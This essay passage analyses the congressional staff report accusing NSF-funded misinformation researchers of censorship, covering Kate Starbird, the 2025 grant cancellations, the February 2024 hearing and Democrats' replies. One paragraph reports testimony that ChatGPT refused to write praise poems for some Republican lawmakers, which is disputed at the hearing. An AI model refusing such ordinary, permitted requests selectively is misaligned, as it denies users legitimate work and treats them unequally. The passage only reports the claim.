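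### Kate Starbird and the two admissions

The staff's second charge was that the researchers knew they were engaged in censorship. To support it, the staff relied on admissions that work against misinformation is "inherently political" and a form of "censorship". The sourcing is weak where it concerns Kate Starbird, who leads the Center for an Informed Public at the University of Washington and is probably the best-known scholar in the field. The footnote for "censorship" cites the Michigan slide, which was not hers. The footnote for "inherently political" cites a comment that somebody else sent to her, which does not show that she agreed with it.

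Without Starbird, the case for a shared private understanding is weak, because it rests only on one team's choice of words in a presentation and one remark that many researchers would happily make in public. Deciding which falsehoods deserve attention is a political judgment in the ordinary sense, but that does not make studying or correcting them censorship.

Starbird was involved in moderation, however. Her centre helped to form the Election Integrity Partnership, which reported election rumours to platforms and was to provide WiseDex with a feed of misleading content about the 2022 elections. She also told Congress in closed testimony that she had advised social media companies directly on their moderation policies, according to the Washington Examiner's *DHS-tied ‘misinformation’ researcher personally advised Big Tech on content moderation* (2024). Such advice goes beyond academic study,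 although it leaves the decisions to the companies.

No reply from Starbird or her centre to the staff report has been found. She had already submitted a written statement to a separate House hearing on alleged "censorship laundering". The hearing record includes it, along with a statement from Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety.

### What researchers said when the grants ended

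The fullest reply from the wider field came in the spring of 2025, when NSF began cancelling grants. Myers (2025), in *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*, reported the researchers' main argument that critics were confusing the study of misinformation with technology companies' enforcement of their own rules. For example, the companies, not researchers, decided to suspend Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

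The cases of several researchers who lost funding seem to support this argument. Lisa Fazio, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, studied how repeating a lie makes people more likely to believe it. Marshall Van Alstyne's team at Boston University was studying how to encourage users to verify the sources of their own posts, and he told Myers that censorship was "really not the nature of our research". Eric Wustrow, a computer engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder, worked on ways to get around censorship in China. He suspected that officials had seen the word "censorship" and assumed it referred to them. His Boulder colleague Casey Fiesler lost a grant on teaching people about AI, the only one of her three grants that she had thought was "totally safe" (Miller and Zimmer, 2025). NSF gave her no explanation.

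The argument is less convincing for Track F, because the programme existed to turn research into products. WiseDex was a tool for the people who delete posts, which puts it between studying how falsehoods spread and deciding what to delete. Six potential customers, two of them very large platforms, had told the Michigan team that they were interested in trying its reviewing tool. The claim that researchers only study the problem is true of Fazio but not of Resnick, and the field would have been easier to defend if its members had made that distinction themselves.

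Myers also noted, correctly, that none of the grant abstracts that The New York Times reviewed called for censoring content, but the abstracts are weak evidence. The WiseDex team wrote of "enforcement" in its public summary, for example, although a team member had used the word "censorship" elsewhere. A better test is what a tool would do to a post that its author wanted people to see. By that test, there is little to criticize in CourseCorrect and Search Lit.

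Some reactions were mostly angry. Wagner called the cancellations a "Friday Night Massacre of accurate information", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported, and a researcher at Starbird's centre wrote that she had been eight months into a two-year appointment. On PBS Wisconsin, Wagner also described a coordinated war on universities and asked who was profiting from it, but offered no evidence that anyone was. More practically, he said his team had passed two rounds of expert review and had reported its progress to NSF every year, so the agency knew what it was paying for.

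By mid-May 2025 NSF had ended more than 1,400 grants, most of them connected with diversity rather than misinformation. A coalition of organisations representing thousands of scientists sued. In September, when the cancellations covered more than 1,600 grants worth over $1 billion, a judge declined to block them while the case continued (Lakhani, 2025, *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn in National Science Foundation*).

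Few of those cuts affected the tools that had started the dispute. The Michigan team had ended WiseDex in 2023, and Meedan dated the end of Co-Insights to 2024, although The Federalist's headline said the tools went missing "After Trump's Election". Search Lit never received Phase 2 funding. Of the four, only CourseCorrect appears to have still had an NSF grant, a $5 million award that was cancelled on 18 April 2025. In 2022, during the Biden administration and more than a year before the staff published their report, NSF had refused to fund the full version of WiseDex.

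## The Democrats' answer on intimidation and the subcommittee's conduct

Democrats in Congress responded to the staff report mostly by questioning the subcommittee's motives and arguing that other matters were more urgent. Neither response can show that the report's accusations are false, which would require disputing its facts. Doubts about motive still give readers a reason to check the evidence more carefully, but an argument about urgency may be correct and have no bearing on the accusations.

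### The hearing of 6 February 2024

The hearing lasted about two and a half hours, and the full transcript is in the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024). Jordan opened with the NSF grants. He quoted the Michigan slide and the MIT proposal, and said NSF had considered blacklisting conservative media.

Plaskett did not mention NSF or Track F in her opening statement. She complained that the hearing was the subcommittee's sixth under the same title, and that the majority had given Democrats the minimum notice without naming a topic or the witnesses. She suggested other subjects, such as tax audits of working-class people and book bans in schools. Then she turned to Donald Trump, who was running for a second term. She cited his remark about being a dictator on "day one", his lawyers' claim that he would be immune from prosecution even if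 he ordered an assassination, and his plan to replace career officials with loyalists.

Her complaint about notice has some support from the other side. Fang (2024) recalled in *Testimony to Congress on the Threat of Online Censorship* that the majority invited him to testify only a few days before the hearing. The staff also released their report on the day of the hearing. Democrats therefore had a fair excuse for not having a detailed answer that morning, but not for long afterwards. No separate statement by Plaskett or minority report on the NSF findings has turned up.

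Seven other Democrats attended. Colin Allred of Texas gave his time to Plaskett, and the other six used theirs as follows.

| Member | Main subject | Closest approach to the staff report |
|---|---|---|
| Gerry Connolly (Virginia) | Warnings about Trump from his former officials | Accused Republicans of "projection" |
| Debbie Wasserman Schultz (Florida) | Abortion | Said no hearing had produced real evidence that the government silenced conservatives |
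| Stephen Lynch (Massachusetts) | Ukraine, Gaza, the border, presidential immunity | Asked to read a bill against Track F before it entered the record |
| John Garamendi (California) | The Insurrection Act | Said a company facing false claims about a product might want MIT's help |
| Sylvia Garcia (Texas) | Immigration | None |
| Dan Goldman (New York) | Trump, and Russian interference in 2016 | Said every witness interviewed in private had denied that officials coerced platforms |

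Garamendi was the only one to touch on a Track F project, and he seems to have misunderstood it. His example of a company answering false claims is closer to Wisconsin's CourseCorrect than to MIT's Search Lit.

Goldman said that, according to more than 30 witnesses, the government had never "coerced, pressured, or threatened" a social media company. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, replied with the date and time that a White House official demanded Twitter take down a parody of one of President Biden's granddaughters. Even if Goldman was right, he was talking about officials' contacts with platforms, not the research grants that the staff report covered.

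The bill Lynch asked to see came from Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican. The one-page bill would have ended funding for Track F, for disinformation research grants in general, and for separate grants on "secure and trustworthy cyberspace". Lynch read it and withdrew his objection. No Democrat at the hearing argued against the bill, although a day later their colleagues on the Science Committee called the research it would have cut off important.

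Plaskett was less dismissive in the question rounds than in her opening. She said the majority's witnesses had offered "interesting" information worth considering, and that Democrats had questioned witnesses about social media at the first two or three hearings. She objected that the subcommittee never took up anything else. Jordan quoted her as saying in her opening that "there is no evidence of censorship". Those words are not in the printed text of her opening, though she did refer to "conspiracy theories". Wasserman Schultz had said something closer to Jordan's quotation a few minutes before he spoke.

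Plaskett contested only one piece of evidence, which concerned a chatbot. Greg Lukianoff had testified that his organisation, FIRE, asked ChatGPT to write a poem on why each member of the subcommittee was the best politician in the country, and that ChatGPT refused only for some Republicans, including Jordan. He took this as a sign of political bias in AI. Plaskett then entered into the record twelve poems that ChatGPT had written on request, one praising her and the others praising every Republican on the subcommittee except Warren Davidson, who had just joined. The poems show that ChatGPT did not always refuse. Lukianoff answered that its output varies between attempts, that he had screenshots, and that the inconsistency favoured one side. Neither ran a controlled test, and ChatGPT was not an NSF project.

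Lee Fang, a majority witness, raised a stronger doubt about the first charge than any Democrat did, but no Democrat followed it up. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, pressed him to agree that Track F had used federal money to restrict speech. Fang would say only that "the potential is there", and that it would be censorship if there was evidence that anyone had used the programmes that way.

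### Norman Eisen's testimony

The Democrats' only witness was Norman Eisen, a fellow at the Brookings Institution who had been Barack Obama's ethics adviser and a lawyer for the House in Trump's first impeachment. In his written statement, *Testimony of Ambassador Norman L. Eisen (Ret.)* (2024), he described his family's losses in the Holocaust as real weaponization of government and urged the subcommittee to look at Trump's plans instead. He also argued that officials may lawfully tell social media companies about dangerous posts, and that the trial judge in *Missouri v. Biden* was wrong to forbid it. He compared AI to trains, which took his mother to Auschwitz and helped his father escape from Warsaw.

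Eisen did not discuss NSF in the written version, but when he spoke, he added that the First Amendment allows the government "to support scientific or scholarly research on AI". This is a brief legal answer to the first charge, but it doesn't settle whether the same freedom extends to building a product for moderators.

Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, then asked Eisen whether he approved of what NSF had done. Eisen said he had not been able to study the staff report, but that on a "quick review" much of the evidence seemed to concern legitimate sponsorship of research. Gaetz interrupted and said that MIT's proposal treated people who revere the Bible and the Constitution as a lesser class. Eisen denied it and asked the committee to release Kate Starbird's testimony and the rest of its interviews. Gaetz correctly pointed out that Starbird had nothing to do with the MIT grant.

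This was the only exchange in which anyone on the Democratic side disputed what a Track F document meant. Eisen was right to ask for context, but he did not need secret testimony to supply it. If Gaetz had let him finish, Eisen would have answered him better by reading a few sentences of MIT's proposal from the staff report's appendix than by appealing generally to "the full record".

### The Science Committee's Democrats

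Zoe Lofgren, Valerie Foushee and Haley Stevens replied the next day in a statement published by Foushee's office. Unlike Plaskett, they discussed NSF and defended its spending on misinformation research. They disputed the staff report's facts in general terms, calling it a "baseless partisan attack", but did not cite any document, project or email from it.

The Democrats asserted in the introduction to their statement that the Science Committee had "exclusive jurisdiction over NSF". Committees do divide up the oversight of agencies, but the House created the Select Subcommittee to investigate violations of civil liberties. An accusation that an agency paid for censorship appears to fit that description, whichever committee handles the agency's ordinary business. The claim would be beside the point even if it were correct, because a committee's jurisdiction doesn't affect whether the emails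 it publishes are genuine.

The Science Committee had its own chance to ask about the grants. According to NewsBusters, a conservative site, NSF official Tess DeBlanc-Knowles appeared before its research subcommittee to discuss AI policy on the day the staff report came out. Issa was the only Republican there who raised the censorship allegations. This somewhat supports the view that Jordan's interest was unusual even within his party, but it also means that the committee claiming sole authority barely addressed the subject.

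The three Democrats described the staff report as part of a decades-long pattern of Republican attacks on scientists, and compared it with earlier attacks on researchers who found that humans were changing the climate. The comparison is most convincing as a reply to the majority's broadest claims, such as the same staff's claim in a November 2023 report that disinformation research is a "pseudoscience", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Chilling effect’ as misinformation research comes under attack* (2023). It is less convincing as a reply to the NSF report, which mainly attacked the purpose of the tools and the conduct of officials. A climate scientist accused of inventing a warming trend can point to the data, but data about how misinformation spreads would not settle whether the government should pay for WiseDex.

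They also warned that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were targeting Americans with disinformation, and that Congress should not help them. This argument has the same weakness as NSF's appeal to foreign threats.

### The evidence of threats

The statement's most serious accusation is that the targeted researchers, including undergraduate and graduate students, faced intimidation by the Judiciary Committee and death threats from "online mobs". There is good evidence that people in the field received threats, but the evidence about Track F researchers is much weaker.

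Starbird's case is among the best documented. People online told her they knew where she lived, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *These academics studied falsehoods spread by Trump. Now Republicans are pressuring them* (2023), and she gave up a Twitter account with about 50,000 followers. Renée DiResta, a former research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, wrote in The Salt Lake Tribune (2024) that the congressional investigations had led to threats and sustained harassment. At a university event covered in GW Today's *The Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics Hosts Panels on Harassment*, both women described threats to family members. The former head of the Department of Homeland Security's short-lived disinformation board reported "credible death threats" in The Bulwark, though she was a government official, not an NSF grantee.

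The students in these accounts were mostly at Stanford. The NZ Herald reported in 2023 that Jordan's committee had asked for the emails of student volunteers on the Election Integrity Partnership and had threatened Stanford with legal action while lawyers for the two sides were still negotiating over the students' privacy. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* accused the committee of publishing students' names. A lawsuit by America First Legal, a conservative group, also identified several of them, so it would be hard to trace any particular threat to the committee.

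None of these accounts connects a death threat to the Michigan, Wisconsin, MIT or Meedan teams. Wagner's complaint about the pressure on CourseCorrect was more modest: he told Times Higher Education that the letter and subpoena had slowed his team down. The subpoena's definition of relevant content covered voter fraud, gender identity and jokes from The Babylon Bee, a conservative satire site. Wagner said the team had "literally" no communications about the listed subjects he named, but a demand that broad takes time to answer even when there is nothing to find.

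Other researchers had an easier time with the committee. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who testified in the summer of 2023, described his testimony as "a pretty open and frank conversation" and thought the committee had learned something about his work. The harassment of Starbird began before Jordan's inquiry and grew worse after she gave a statement to the separate committee investigating the attack on the Capitol. Jordan's inquiry probably made life more dangerous for some researchers who already had enemies, but he did not create the hostility.

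### How far motive can answer a charge

The argument for answering on motive and process is that the majority staff controlled the evidence, which included 29 depositions by Plaskett's count. The House Judiciary Committee did post at least one transcript, of its interview with Alex Stamos, the Stanford observatory's former director. In it, a majority lawyer tells Stamos that the staff will collect every copy of the exhibits at the end, which would make it harder for a witness to challenge later quotations from them. Readers have good reason to distrust excerpts produced this way, and the staff's handling of Starbird and MIT shows that this distrust was sometimes justified.

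Free speech groups with no stake in defending Democrats also objected to the investigation. FIRE's *Statement on congressional letters and subpoenas to researchers studying ‘misinformation’* warned that the demands on Stanford's researchers raised "serious red flags" because they could deter future work on controversial subjects. FIRE's president appeared as a witness for the majority on 6 February, but no Democrat asked him about this warning. Alex Abdo, a lawyer at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, told Times Higher Education that researchers have their own First Amendment right to study what they like and to report posts to platforms.

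Jordan later strengthened the argument himself. *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research* (Jackson, 2024) recounts that he posted "Free speech wins again!" when news broke in June 2024 that Stanford might dismantle its observatory. The observatory was a research group at a private university, and its researchers had speech rights too. The chairman's celebration is hard to reconcile with a purely neutral inquiry into government conduct.

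Still, the subcommittee's motives do not change what NSF staff wrote. Jordan and Katelynn Richardson both raised NSF's media strategy at the hearing, and Richardson also cited the emails about removing videos. The Democrats did not dispute that the emails were genuine, explain them, or say that NSF should not have written them. Lofgren, Foushee and Stevens could have condemned the harassment of students and also asked NSF why its staff wanted to hide public videos. Asking would have done them little harm and made their claim to be NSF's proper overseers more convincing.

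Trump's possible return, which Democrats treated as a reason to drop the subject of government and online speech, was at least as good a reason to take it up. Lukianoff, who described himself as on the left, told the hearing that anyone afraid of "the next guy abusing that power" should want limits now on officials' pressure on platforms. The same reasoning applies to a moderation tool built with public money, which a later administration could try to use against different people.

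### Later statements, 2025 and 2026

The House Judiciary Committee held another hearing on the subject on 12 February 2025, after Trump had returned to office. In the hearing record, *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2025), Jordan listed the Stanford Internet Observatory among several organisations that were now "out of business". He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had written to the committee that the Biden administration pressured his company to censor. If so, Goldman's claim a year earlier that nobody had been pressured was too strong.

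Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, made a more substantial argument than Plaskett had, saying that social media platforms are private speakers and, like newspapers, are free to exclude content that breaks their policies. If Republicans wanted platforms open to everyone, he said, they should also defend critics whom Elon Musk had removed from X. The point about private speakers bears on the first charge, since a platform using WiseDex would be exercising a right, but it does not settle whether NSF should have paid for the tool. Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat, entered excerpts from 15 of the committee's interviews into the record, which was a more useful response to selective quotation than complaining about it. Thirteen of those interviews took place before the staff published their report on NSF.

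In April 2025 the Science Committee's Democrats answered attacks on NSF at length in *Defending Hidden Figures*, a staff report on the agency's grants for widening participation in science. They produced nothing comparable on Track F.

In June 2026 the Democrats wrote to NSF's acting director to demand an explanation for the agency's secret refusal to fund four universities (*Democratic Members Slam NSF for Covert Blacklisting of Universities*, 2026). That dispute is not about misinformation research, and a policy in force for weeks is more serious than a list of media outlets that NSF's staff and grantees dropped from a draft. But the Democrats complained that they had learned of the policy from the press and that the administration lacked transparency, which is close to what Jordan had said about NSF in 2024.
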